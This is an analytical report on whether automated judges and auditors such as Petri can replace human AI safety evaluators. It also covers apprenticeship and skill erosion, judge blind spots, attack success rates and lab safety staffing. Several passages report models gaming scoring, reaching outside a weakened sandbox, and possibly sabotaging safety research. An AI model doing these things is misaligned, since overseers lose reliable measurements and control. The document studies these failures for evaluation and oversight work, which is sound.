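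In robotic surgery, one surgeon controls all the instruments from a console and no longer needs the trainee's help. Giving a trainee a turn means handing over the controls and slowing down the operation, so trainees mostly watch. Beane found that the approved way of learning worked well for open surgery but failed for robotic surgery, where only a minority of trainees became competent. Those who did had specialised in robotics earlier than they were meant to, practised with simulators and videos, and found chances to operate near the limit of their ability with little supervision. Some of this broke the hospitals' rules or norms.

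Beane's fieldwork is good evidence of how the training broke down, but it doesn't measure how patients fared. The robot in his study disrupted the apprenticeship just by letting an expert work without a junior, even though it made no decisions. An automated judge likewise lets a senior evaluator work without a junior.

### What economists' models add

In *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2026), Enrique Ide, an economist at IESE Business School, models how this could affect a whole profession. In the model, everyone is first a novice and then an expert. Experts differ in skill, and anyone can see how good an expert is, but only people who work beside her learn how she does it. A novice ends up exactly as skilled as his mentor.

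Each project needs an expert and involves a number of routine tasks. Machines do some of these tasks and novices do the rest, so every working expert takes on several novices. The novices would pay to work for the best experts, but they have no savings and can't borrow against their future expertise, so the most they can do is work for free. The best experts therefore have more applicants than places.

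Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are six novices and three experts with skills of 10, 8 and 6. Each project needs three novices, so the best two experts take three each and the weakest takes none. The next generation's average skill is 9. Then a machine takes over some routine tasks, and a project needs only two novices. All three experts can now run a project, each with two novices. Everyone still has a job and output rises immediately, but the next generation's average skill is only 8.

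In Ide's model, the loss persists because novices trained by weaker mentors become weaker mentors themselves. The best experts have no reason to prevent it, since would-be novices can't pay them for the lost training places. But if the machine saves experts enough time to run two projects at once, the best expert takes four novices, the second-best takes two, and average skill rises to about 9.3.

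Much of this follows from assuming that novices copy their mentors perfectly and can't learn the same things any other way. Nobody has yet measured whether AI sends juniors to weaker mentors, and Ide says direct evidence is scarce, though he has anecdotal reports of graduates joining smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them.

Caosun and Aral's *The Augmentation Trap* (2026) models one worker whose manager decides how heavily he uses AI. This account follows *The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026), a working paper that extends their model. More AI use raises output now but erodes the worker's skill, and part of the AI's benefit depends on that skill. A manager may rationally accept some erosion, but one whose incentives favour the short term may accept far too much, which is the trap. Skill erosion from AI use is an assumption of the model. The colonoscopy and learning studies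 support it in some settings and contradict it in others.

Catrinescu extends the single-worker model to a firm with juniors and seniors, and assumes that tools get their tacit knowledge from people's unassisted practice, which the tools then displace. In this model, demand for juniors falls first, reaching its low in 2027. Later, as the tools take over more of the seniors' work, juniors with AI replace seniors, and the junior share of staff rises from 58 to 66 per cent by 2035. But juniors can become seniors only by practising on work that the tools can't do, and there is less of that work every year. The firm loses no output until 2032 and only 1.5 per cent by 2035, while its capacity to handle work that the tools can't do falls by 41 per cent or more.

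Those dates and percentages come from a simulation and are not forecasts. Catrinescu has no measurement of how fast tools absorb tacit knowledge and calls this rate the least certain number in the model. The model is useful because it shows how a firm's output could look healthy for years while the firm lost the people it would need for unfamiliar work.

Xu, Hou and colleagues reach a more hopeful result in *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2026). In their model, AI makes confident mistakes that only people who know the subject can catch. A firm that automates junior work then does best by hiring fewer but more knowledgeable juniors to check what the AI produces. If the firm instead uses AI to assist its juniors, it can hire people who know less. The model mainly covers which skills a firm will want, and deals much less with how juniors acquire them. If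 every lab hires only people who can already check an automated judge, someone else must have trained those people.

Catrinescu cites payroll data to June 2026 in which employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. Experienced workers in the same occupations had no comparable gap. But the models of Catrinescu and of Xu and colleagues predict fewer junior jobs, and Ide's allows for them, so the payroll data can't show which model is right. To find out, researchers would have to track who taught individual juniors and what those juniors could do five years later.

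### A junior evaluator's first year

In the water-plant lab, a junior evaluator's first job used to be reading transcripts. Suppose he read 60 a week for 50 weeks, or 3,000 in his first year. Most were dull, but he learned from them what an ordinary run looks like, which he needed to know to recognise a strange one. If one run in 500 contained a kind of failure nobody had listed, he would have come across it about six times.

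Now the automated judge screens every transcript, and he reads only the ten a week that it flags. Those add up to about 500 a year, all containing something the judge can already detect, so he may not see the unlisted failure even once. He will get good at confirming the judge's verdicts, and his manager could easily mistake this for skill at evaluation.

He also sees less of the senior evaluator. She used to explain the odd cases to him because she needed him to read the other transcripts, much as Beane's open surgeons taught the trainees whose help they needed. Once the judge reads those transcripts, teaching him takes her time without saving her any work. If she has three juniors and the lab moves two of them to a newer team with a less experienced leader, the lab has done what Ide's model describes, even though no one has lost a job.

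A trainee surgeon can't operate without putting a patient at risk, but a junior evaluator can practise safely on the lab's thousands of old transcripts. He could read a few hundred before seeing any of the judge's verdicts, at a cost to the lab of some weeks of his salary. He could also start on disputed runs, such as those in which the model wrote out a plan and stopped, if someone experienced went through his answers with him. Catrinescu's model supports this approach, since it predicts that a firm keeps producing seniors only if it deliberately gives juniors the work that the tool can't do and makes them answerable for it.

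### Skills nobody needs, and tools that teach

Losing unaided skill may not matter if the tool is always available. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. A patient might reasonably prefer a doctor who always uses the software, even if that doctor has become worse without it. The gain may be smaller in everyday practice, since the experienced doctors in the Norwegian trial found no more polyps with the tool than without it. Some of an evaluator's old skills are surely dispensable too, such as adding up 200 scores by hand.

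The argument is weaker for the skill of reading transcripts, because an evaluator needs it to tell when the automated judge is wrong. The skill matters whenever the judge makes a mistake, whereas a doctor's unaided skill matters most when the software is off. The value of transcript reading to the lab therefore depends on how often the judge fails and whether another tool would catch the failure.

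AI can also teach. In a trial of 968 people that Fan reviews, Kumar and colleagues had participants practise empathetic conversation while an AI assessed and guided them. Participants improved by 0.98 standard deviations, a very large effect, on most of the qualities measured. This is encouraging because judging what to say to a distressed person is closer to tacit skill than answering a programming quiz is. *AI Cosmos* (2026) reports larger immediate learning gains from an AI system designed for teaching than from a plain assistant (0.56 standard deviations), though its advantage over a chatbot told to act as a teacher could have been due to chance. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that training with AI improved the quality of trainees' later colonoscopies, but they compared only six doctors.

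These results count against Ide's assumption that a novice can learn tacit skill only by working beside an expert. They don't refute it, since the trials were short and none tried to teach anything that takes years to learn. But if a tool can pass on even half of what a senior evaluator knows, novices lose less when they no longer work beside her.

The design of an AI tool strongly affects how well people later work without it. In another trial in Fan's review, Bastani and colleagues gave about 1,000 secondary-school students either no AI or one of two mathematics tutors built on the same model. Students with the plain version scored 48 per cent higher on practice problems than those without AI, but 17 per cent lower on a later exam they took unaided. The other version, which gave hints instead of solutions, raised practice scores by 127 per cent, and its users did not do detectably worse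 in the exam.

The difference between the two tutors was a layer of instructions and restrictions, so a lab could cheaply build something similar for its junior evaluators. Getting the evaluators to use it may be harder. In their early pilots, Shen and Tamkin told some of the programmers not to use AI, and a quarter to a third of those programmers used it anyway.

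## What automated evaluators can and cannot take over

The junior evaluator's lost practice endangers the lab only if the automated tools miss things he would have learned to notice. The fourth claim behind the worry is that the tools do not replace what the lab has lost. This claim is easier to test than the others because researchers can give the same transcripts to people and to a model and compare their answers. They have done this many times, and the results depend heavily on the question they asked.

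### An automated audit, step by step

Petri, an open-source tool, is a good example of automated auditing because Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes both how the tool works and where it went wrong. Its library of scenarios remains available after the people who wrote them leave. In one case study, researchers used Petri to find out whether a model that discovers wrongdoing at the organisation it works for will report it to outsiders without being told to.

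A person has to think of that question. She then writes a seed instruction, which describes in ordinary language the situation she wants to create. In the case study, the target (the model under test) worked for a fictional organisation and had a routine task, such as summarising documents for a meeting. Evidence of wrongdoing was buried deep in the files.

A second model, called the auditor, turns the seed into a simulated world. It writes the target's instructions, invents tools such as an email account, makes up the results when the target uses them, and plays any people the target talks to. If an approach fails, the auditor can roll the conversation back to an earlier point and try something else. Anthropic's diagram of the process also includes "prefill", where the auditor writes the start of the target's reply.

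A third model acts as the judge. It first copies the important passages of the transcript, then uses them to write a summary and score the transcript. By default, it scores the transcript on 36 scales, such as deception of the user and self-preservation. The developers found that the judge invented far fewer details when it had to quote first.

Finally, people sort the transcripts by score, read the most interesting ones and rewrite the seeds. In the case study, researchers who read transcripts identified four factors that might affect whether a model reported wrongdoing, and tested each separately. They found that models sometimes tried to report conduct that the scenario described as harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets.

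Human judgement also went into the auditor itself, though users of the tool won't see it. Early versions asked leading questions, set up obviously artificial scenes or stopped after one refusal. The developers noticed these faults by reading transcripts and rewrote the auditor's instructions. A subtler fault was that the auditor sometimes cast the target as an assistant that raised a concern and waited for orders, then asked it, "Are there any authorities that should know?" A target that contacted the authorities after this hint was following instructions, so the run no longer tested what it would do on its own. A judge could have scored that transcript correctly on every scale without revealing that the test had failed.

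In October 2025, Anthropic reported that models were good at turning one seed into many variants but not particularly strong at inventing scenarios and strategies from scratch. Models have improved a lot since then, so this may be out of date. Petri now belongs to a collaboration between Meridian Labs and the UK AI Security Institute. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* lists more than 170 built-in seeds, up from 111 at launch.

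### Where automation is clearly better

People could not do this work by hand at a similar scale. In Petri's first trial, Anthropic tested 14 models on 111 seeds, with five models taking turns as the auditor, which produced 7,770 transcripts. At 20 minutes each, a person would need about 2,600 hours to read them, well over a working year. The same five models, acting as judges, then each scored every transcript. Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

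Judges also do well on narrow questions. *TACT-Bench* (2026), a test of how AI agents with tools respond to manipulative users, first uses a database to check whether the agent did anything forbidden. The judge then classifies only the runs that pass, according to whether the agent explicitly refused the harmful request or avoided harm in some other way, perhaps by getting confused. Two people who did not know the judge's answers labelled 100 of these runs, and on average they agreed with the judge on 95 per cent of them.

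Raw agreement can overstate a judge's accuracy, because two markers who guess will sometimes agree. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The judge in TACT-Bench called 58 of the 100 runs refusals. If people chose "refusal" equally often but at random, they would agree with the judge about 51 per cent of the time (0.58² + 0.42²). Actual agreement was 44 percentage points higher, out of a possible 49, which gives a kappa of about 0.90. That is very good, and a lab would gain little by paying an experienced evaluator to decide whether each of 10,000 runs was a refusal.

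Models can also find problems that nobody had time to look for. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had Claude add a short safety assessment after each of its replies to users. With Claude Fable 5, these assessments flagged 78 per cent of the conversations that a stronger automated classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94 per cent of the high-priority ones, while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the rest. The researchers report that since June the method has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed.

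People still have to review the flags. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 out of a million conversations are harmful. The method would flag 780 of them along with about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about 7 per cent of the flags would be correct. Claude therefore also gives each conversation a priority score for human review. Zhang and colleagues measured the method against another model's verdicts, so their figures don't show how often both models miss something a person would catch.

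The strongest evidence that automation can replace expert work is still the August 2026 study by Chen and colleagues. Automated researchers reduced all ten failures and beat 28 experienced people on the seven that both groups worked on. But each person had at most eight hours, so the study compared automation with quick human ideas rather than the best a human team could do. It is still a reason for labs not to keep experts busy repairing failures that already have benchmarks.

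### Harder questions for a judge

Automated judges do worse on questions that have no clear rule for answering them. *PowerBench* (2026), which tests for bias in how models handle requests that would shift power, compared several candidate judges with human annotators on 60 replies. The chosen judge agreed with the annotators on whether a reply was a refusal about as well as they agreed with one another, but no candidate reached a useful level of agreement on whether a reply was harmful.

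The human annotators did not agree very well with each other either. Even on refusals, their kappa was only 0.62, and they were unanimous on 72 per cent of the replies. When people disagree this much, a low score for the judge may mean that the question is vague. A lab can improve the question, but it needs someone who understands why the annotators disagreed and can tell a badly worded rubric from a hard case.

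Small differences between judges can also change a result. PowerBench compared two judges on 2,880 replies, and they disagreed on only 151. In 133 of those, the chosen judge recorded a refusal and the other did not. Switching to the other judge would therefore lower the measured refusal rate by four percentage points, although the model's replies were the same. A lab that changed judges between two generations of its model could easily mistake the difference for a change in the model.

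Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) points out that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of tests that somebody built. Kumari reports that Anthropic has noted several faults in automated judges. They may overlook harmful information, favour longer replies, prefer models made by the same company, or pass a reply that contains dangerous instructions because it also includes a warning.

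The paper also recommends that labs test whole conversations. A model that handles the first message well "may respond inappropriately by the fifth" (quoted by Ryan in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*). In one of Anthropic's examples, a user planning a romance scam claims to be helping a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question seems innocent, and the plan to target vulnerable people is clear only from the whole conversation. Anthropic recommends failing the target model if it gives an inappropriate reply at any point in such a conversation.

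Automation makes such tests practical, since a model can play the scammer thousands of times. But someone has to know how romance scams work, which is why Anthropic wants psychologists, biologists, political scientists and other specialists to help design the tests. They can say which situations are realistic and what a good reply would be. An experienced model evaluator may know neither, so these recommendations support hiring outside specialists as much as keeping the existing team.

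A judge's scores also can't determine whether a model is safe enough to release. Anthropic warned in 2025 that Petri's scores are rarely useful in absolute terms, because they average over many scenarios that weren't meant to provoke the behaviour being scored. They are more useful for comparing models. But a capability threshold is an absolute level, so people have to decide whether a model has reached it.

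### Judges with the same blind spots

In its guidance on evaluation design, Anthropic suggests that researchers consider scoring a model with a different model. This could matter more than the judge's overall accuracy, as an example with invented numbers shows.

Suppose a lab tests its judge on 100 harmful replies collected from many models, and the judge catches 95. The five it misses are all like the romance scam, where the harm is visible only in the conversation as a whole. The lab then uses the judge to test a new model from the same family as the judge, which shares its weakness. Safety training has removed most of the new model's obvious harms, so of the 100 harmful replies it gives during the test, 20 are obvious and 80 resemble the romance scam. The judge catches only the 20 obvious ones.

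The lab believes its judge catches 95 per cent of harmful replies, so when the judge flags 20, the lab estimates that the new model gave about 21 (20 ÷ 0.95). The true number is 100, almost five times as many. The 95 per cent figure was correct for the replies on which the lab measured it, but the new model's harmful replies were mostly of the kinds the judge was worst at catching. A cruder judge that caught 80 per cent of harmful replies of every kind would have found 80 of them.

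Real models share only some of their blind spots, and it is hard to tell how many. In *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), a study of safety decisions by AI agents, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google scored the same replies for harm, and all three agreed on 87.2 per cent of them. Three judges that were each right 95 per cent of the time and made their mistakes independently would all agree on about 86 per cent, but three much less accurate judges could agree just as often if they made the same mistakes. Distinguishing these cases requires labels from another source, usually people.

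PowerBench provides a better clue to whether automated judges share mistakes. Its panels of three or five judges did no better than the single judge that the researchers had chosen. If judges erred independently, a majority vote would cancel out many of their mistakes. For example, three judges that were each right 85 per cent of the time would be right about 94 per cent of the time as a panel. Shared mistakes would explain the lack of improvement, but so would weaker judges outvoting a strong one. Chance could also hide an improvement, because there were only 60 replies and a rise from 85 to 94 per cent would change the result on only five or six of them.

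A model may recognise problems afterwards that it missed at the time. For example, if a user draws it into a harmful conversation one step at a time, it may see the pattern when it reviews the whole exchange. This may partly explain why Claude's assessments of its own conversations work as well as they do. A judge that shares an origin with its target can therefore still be useful, but the shared origin is a reason to test the judge on the target's own mistakes.

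Human teams have shared blind spots too. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or closely related work. One interviewee said that red teamers who know how their colleagues trained a model tend to look for bugs suggested by that training, and become less creative. If so, long experience inside one lab can make an evaluator's mistakes more like the developers'. A judge from another company might then add more than another colleague from the same lab.

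Models could also do safety work badly for reasons other than a lack of ability. UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes simulations of how models might behave when AI companies use them for such research. Misaligned behaviour there could make future models less safe in ways that are hard to detect. A more ordinary problem is that models take shortcuts. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that in tests by the company Gray Swan, models gamed the scoring in 0.8 to 62.8 per cent of runs, depending on the model. A lab that lets a model build or score its tests needs to know how often that model does this.

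### Attack success rates that measure different things

A manager deciding whether software can replace a red team will probably want to compare their attack success rates, the share of attacks that get the target to misbehave. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that such comparisons often don't support the conclusions people draw from them. They imagine a new jailbreak that succeeds 65 per cent of the time and an older one that succeeds 40 per cent, and ask whether the new one is better.

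Whether a new attack method scores higher than an older one depends partly on how many tries each gets. Suppose the older method gets one try at each harmful request and succeeds 40 per cent of the time. The new method has only a 10 per cent chance per try, but it gets ten tries at each request and scores a success if any of them works. If the tries are independent, the new method will succeed on about 65 per cent of requests (1 − 0.9¹⁰) and get the higher score. With ten tries per request, the older method would succeed on more than 99 per cent.

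Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that are together sufficient for a meaningful comparison of two success rates. The first is conceptual coherence: the rates must estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare. Comparing a rate based on ten tries with a rate based on one is a mistake similar to comparing two-year survival under a new medical treatment with three-year survival under an old one. The second is measurement validity: each rate must accurately measure what it is supposed to measure. If the judge counts vague or useless replies as successes, the rate will be too high however many attacks the lab runs.

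Success rates can also vary for other reasons. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026) warn in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* that a success rate is specific to one session and may not be reproducible. They add that attacks must suit the application, so a banking chatbot should be tested with questions about banking. Results from capability tests can vary too. OpenAI notes that a model may finish a task when the harness retries failed actions, even if it never does so in a simpler harness.

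Even a fair comparison of success rates may not be enough for the manager, because it doesn't measure how many different weaknesses the attacks exploit. Suppose the software succeeds in 6,000 of 10,000 attacks, all of which exploit the same weakness, while the red team succeeds in 20 of 100 and finds eight different weaknesses. The software has three times the success rate, but the red team has found more for the developers to fix. Counting distinct weaknesses would be more useful here, although someone must decide when two attacks exploit the same one.

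### People still choose what to look for

Automated red teams follow instructions that people write. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated. Instructions for people usually open with an objective, may suggest topics or strategies, and often specify what is off limits. One exercise essentially told people to "make the AI behave badly" and left the rest to their judgement. Instructions for models usually assign a role and a goal, specify the output format, and often state that the model has no ethical constraints.

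Feffer and colleagues then tested how much the wording of red-teaming instructions matters. They took five sets of instructions from real exercises with human red teams and adapted each to three kinds of harm at three levels of detail. For example, the levels might be physical harm, loss of life, and loss of life by one particular method. One attacking model generated 100 attacks from each of the resulting 45 versions, and the researchers tried every attack on five target models, for a total of 22,500 attempts.

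The broadest and narrowest instructions both produced more successful attacks than those in between. Instructions with examples produced more than those without, and instructions that explicitly defined the harm produced fewer than those that didn't. The same patterns appeared when a frontier model was both attacker and target. The effects of examples and definitions are less certain than the number of attacks suggests, because those features came from only five original texts, which also differed in other ways. Still, a lab that hands red teaming to a model leaves at least one decision to humans, because whoever writes the instructions limits which harms the exercise can find.

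Anthropic's Siren test shows how much the wording of instructions can affect a result. The test gives Claude routine tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment that the model is supposed to stay inside, and leaves something useful outside. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026) quotes the company's result that recent models looked outside the sandbox, or reached or tried to reach something there, in 21 to 32 per cent of runs. When the instructions described the sandbox and its rules, the rate fell to about 2 per cent or less. Software can produce both numbers overnight, but a person has to decide which is closer to how customers will use the model and whether to publish both.

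Tools can also push people to decide what to test too early. In *Claude's new auto eval tool*, Husain (2026) tried Anthropic's evaluation-building software on conversations from an apartment-leasing assistant. The software listed several possible failures and prompted him to pick one before he had read any conversations. It recommended testing the rules for transferring calls, but he couldn't tell whether the assistant was breaking those rules or whether that mattered. He argues that people should read the data first. This problem would matter more in a safety test, where an evaluator who accepted a tool's list of likely failures would find only what was on the list.

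A university researcher interviewed by Ren and colleagues made the stronger claim that specialists must provide the first examples and principles in a new domain, because an automated tool has nothing to start from. This is plausible and fits what Anthropic found with Petri's seeds, but it is one person's opinion. In the same study, 11 of the 15 red teamers asked about automated tools had high hopes for them but did not rely on the existing ones, which some called inaccurate or poorly suited to their needs. The study appeared in November 2025, and the tools have improved since.

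The interviews are weak evidence about veterans in particular. More than half of the participants had less than a year's experience, and their average age was 26. Some hardly used their judgement in their work. One was on a team of four who each monitored an assigned list of keywords and did not discuss any wider goal. A lab could automate a job like that without losing any expertise, because the job required none. Another participant used ChatGPT to rewrite scarce examples of convincing misinformation into many variants, and his whole team adopted the method. He chose the strategy that the model used to generate the variants, much as with Petri's seeds.

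### Judging whether the work is any good

Research is a harder test of judgement than scoring, because the researcher has to decide what would count as an answer. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues reported two case studies in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* The agents did the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two cases are very few, and people may be hard to please about their own research questions. The contrast with Chen and colleagues' result is still informative, because open-ended research has no benchmark to show whether an answer is right.

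Models have also had limited success at judging other people's ideas. Kumari reports that in August 2026 Anthropic introduced TASTE, a benchmark that tests how well models assess proposals for AI safety research. The model Anthropic tested agreed with experienced researchers in 60 per cent of cases. That figure would be easier to interpret alongside the rate at which experienced researchers agree with each other, which may not be very high.

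Anthropic's biological tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, published in November 2026, support the same conclusion. Teams used the model to work on difficult problems, and human graders assessed their reports. According to the system card, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. But no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but it overestimated how new its ideas were and misjudged which technical details mattered.

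An evaluator needs those skills to decide whether a dangerous plan would work, so a model that lacks them is a poor replacement for human graders. Mowshowitz also doubts the human side of the process. He thinks Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides largely by feel whether the model has crossed a threshold, without making clear what result would have changed the decision. He agrees with most of the decisions but isn't convinced the method would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. Keeping experienced graders would not solve that problem unless the lab also wrote down what result would worry them.

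The limits of automated evaluators are changing quickly. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) describes a METR analysis that found Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, said METR had concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. These findings are about building models rather than evaluating them, but a lab that plans its evaluation staff around what models can't do should expect to revise the plan within months.

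The table divides an evaluator's work according to the evidence so far. The dates show when the evidence appeared, and the older entries are the most likely to have changed.

| Step | Who can do it | Evidence and date |
|---|---|---|
| Turn one scenario into many variants | Automated well | Anthropic on Petri, October 2025 |
| Search for fixes to a failure that has a benchmark | Automated well | Chen and colleagues, August 2026 |
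| Decide whether a reply explicitly refuses a request | Automated well if the rule is clear | *TACT-Bench*, November 2026 |
| Play the user or simulate an environment | Automated with checks for leading questions and unrealistic scenes | Anthropic on Petri, October 2025 |
| Flag suspicious conversations | Automated with human review of the flags | Zhang and colleagues, October 2026 |
| Decide whether a reply is harmful | Automated with checks against expert labels | *PowerBench*, October 2026 |
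| Provide the first examples in a new domain | Still dependent on people, in one practitioner's view | Ren and colleagues, November 2025 |
| Decide whether open-ended research has answered its question | Still dependent on people | Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026 |
| Choose which failures to look for | Still dependent on people, with suggestions from models | Husain, September 2026; Feffer and colleagues, November 2026 |
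| Judge whether a dangerous plan is feasible | Still dependent on people | Mythos 5.2 system card, quoted by Mowshowitz, November 2026 |

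## How AI labs staff safety and evaluation work

Someone at the lab still has to judge whether a dangerous plan would work and choose which failures to look for. Outsiders don't know how many people at each frontier lab can do this well, because the labs don't publish the figure. The public evidence is mainly one rough estimate of how many safety staff there are and a detailed but one-sided record of who has left OpenAI.

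### How many people do the work

In March 2026 a Bloomberg Opinion columnist, writing in Mint, reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI had declined to give figures on their safety staff. The columnist instead asked Glass.ai, a London business-intelligence firm, for an estimate. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public pages, and found 373 people doing safety-related work full time, about 3.4 per cent of the four labs' more than 11,000 employees.

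Three of the labs said the estimate was too low, but none gave its own figure. Anthropic said Glass.ai's count of 119 people there "materially understates" the number whose daily job is to reduce risks from advanced AI, because safety work is part of all its key teams. OpenAI said its safety teams were large and growing, and Google DeepMind said an extensive team contributed across the company. xAI did not reply.

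The labs could easily be right. Someone whose profile says only "member of technical staff" may spend all day testing models, and Glass.ai tried to include such people but could find only those who had described their work publicly. But the estimate may also be too high in places, because it includes fellows on temporary contracts and participants in bug bounties, in which a company pays outsiders to report faults. Even if the true number were three times as high, safety staff would be only about a tenth of the workforce.

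The total also depends heavily on what counts as safety work. In 2026 Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Counting all of them as safety staff would more than double Glass.ai's figure for the company, although most of them may not know how to evaluate a model. Glass.ai defined safety work broadly, covering alignment, security and the protection of users' mental health. The number of people who design and interpret safety evaluations is therefore unknown, and could be well below 373 even if that total undercounts safety staff.

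A head count is also a poor measure of how much depends on each person. The column says one person was the main author of Anthropic's constitution, the 84-page document that sets out how Claude should behave, and treats this as a sign of how little labs invest in safety. But it also says a core team of roughly a dozen did most of DeepMind's Nobel-winning work on protein folding, so small teams can achieve a lot. Both projects may have a low truck factor, meaning that losing a few people could stall the work.

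Safety staff also need computing power and time. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on how to control very capable AI. The New Yorker later found that the team had received only 1 or 2 per cent, according to Tech Brew. Time matters because ten evaluators with three months may learn more about a model than thirty with a week. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. OpenAI disputed this description, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*.

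### One safety team or several

A lab can put its evaluators in a central safety team or spread them among the teams that build models and products, but either choice could lose an advantage of the other.

The main argument for a central team is independence. If the water-plant evaluator works for the manager who is trying to release the model, that manager decides her pay, so she has a reason to interpret doubtful results favorably. In a central team, her manager's job is to find problems. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) points out that a central team also gives regulators, journalists and the lab's own staff someone to hold responsible for a decision.

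Evaluators also share what they learn more easily in a central team. Suppose a lab has twelve evaluators, four each for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. A single team would have 66 pairs of colleagues who might talk to each other, while three separate teams would have only 18 in total. If a cyber evaluator finds a leftover password in her simulated network, the biology evaluators need to know, because their own test environment may have the same fault. They will probably hear about it at lunch if they are all on one team, but if they are on separate teams, somebody has to think of telling them.

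An evaluator who works alongside a model's developers can point out a problem while it is still easy to fix, whereas one who first sees the model a week before release can do little except object to it. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, made this argument when the company reorganised its safety work in July 2026. He wanted safety work to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*.

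The Next Web adds that a central team can become a place where people file warnings instead of acting on them, and that many security organisations have moved specialists into engineering teams for this reason. Working with developers also gives evaluators more to learn from, because they see which of their predictions come true, and developers come to trust their judgement. The 18 pairs in the example do not include these new connections.

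Labs can place safety staff in development teams and also keep a separate safety team. Anthropic says safety is "not siloed into one function", but it also has a standing red team. A lab could place evaluators with developers while a separate manager sets their pay and protects their right to object. The evaluators could then meet every week to compare the faults they have found. These meetings take some of their time, and a lab in a hurry may cancel them first.

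### OpenAI's reorganisations

OpenAI has changed its arrangements so often that it is hard to say which of these structures it has really tried. Four teams had broad responsibility for risks from advanced AI:

| Team | Purpose | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Work out how to build smarter-than-human AI safely | OpenAI disbanded it in May 2024, and both leaders left |
| AGI Readiness | Advise on preparing for artificial general intelligence, AI able to do most intellectual work | OpenAI moved its work to other departments in October 2024, when its leader resigned |
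| Mission Alignment | Apparently a successor to Superalignment | OpenAI disbanded it in February 2026 |
| Preparedness | Assess catastrophic risks and design ways to contain them | OpenAI divided responsibility by subject in July 2026, but denies disbanding the team |

The first two entries and the purpose of the Preparedness team come from Obsolete and The Next Web. The Mission Alignment entry comes from Gizmodo. That team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became the company's "chief futurist" when the team ended, and he resigned in July.

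That month OpenAI also lost its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, who had joined in 2021. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, reported that the company was merging safety and research under a new vice-president, Mia Glaese. Saachi Jain, who had previously led safety teams at OpenAI, became interim head of safety systems and reported to Glaese. Jain therefore already knew the people and their work. But safety and research now had the same boss, so any disagreement between them that Glaese couldn't settle would reach top management through one person.

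In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and given responsibility for subjects such as biology and cybersecurity to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI replied on 18 August, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." It said its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The Next Web, which published this denial above its original article, notes that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

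Both accounts describe responsibility divided by subject, but they differ over whether the result is still a team. That matters less than whether its members still work together. The subject leaders may keep most of what the old team shared if Jain brings them together regularly, but having a common manager won't do much to preserve it if they meet only when a launch is due.

The change also did not clearly reduce the number of staff. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* describes it as staff cuts, but The Next Web reports that nobody appears to have lost a job. Dylan Scandinaro, who had led Preparedness, stayed at OpenAI to work on the risks of AI that improves itself, so people could still ask him about the old team's decisions.

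Preparedness had already lost several leaders. Aleksander Mądry led it for about seven months before OpenAI moved him to work on reasoning in July 2024. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, left after about eight months and became an "intern" on a healthcare team. Scandinaro arrived from Anthropic in February 2026 and held the job for about five months. None of the three led the team for a full year, so none could compare a year of release decisions with their outcomes.

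OpenAI had already divided the work by April 2025, when a spokesperson told Obsolete that several teams shared preparedness, with separate work on capabilities, evaluations and safety mitigations. That split was by type of work, while the 2026 split was by type of danger. A team that evaluates everything can learn general lessons about broken tests, and a team that handles only biology can learn more about what an attacker would need. Either arrangement could serve a lab well if it lasted long enough, but after each change evaluators have to relearn whom to ask about what, even if they all keep their jobs. A former employee told Obsolete that safety procedures were so separated that "I could never really tell what we had promised."

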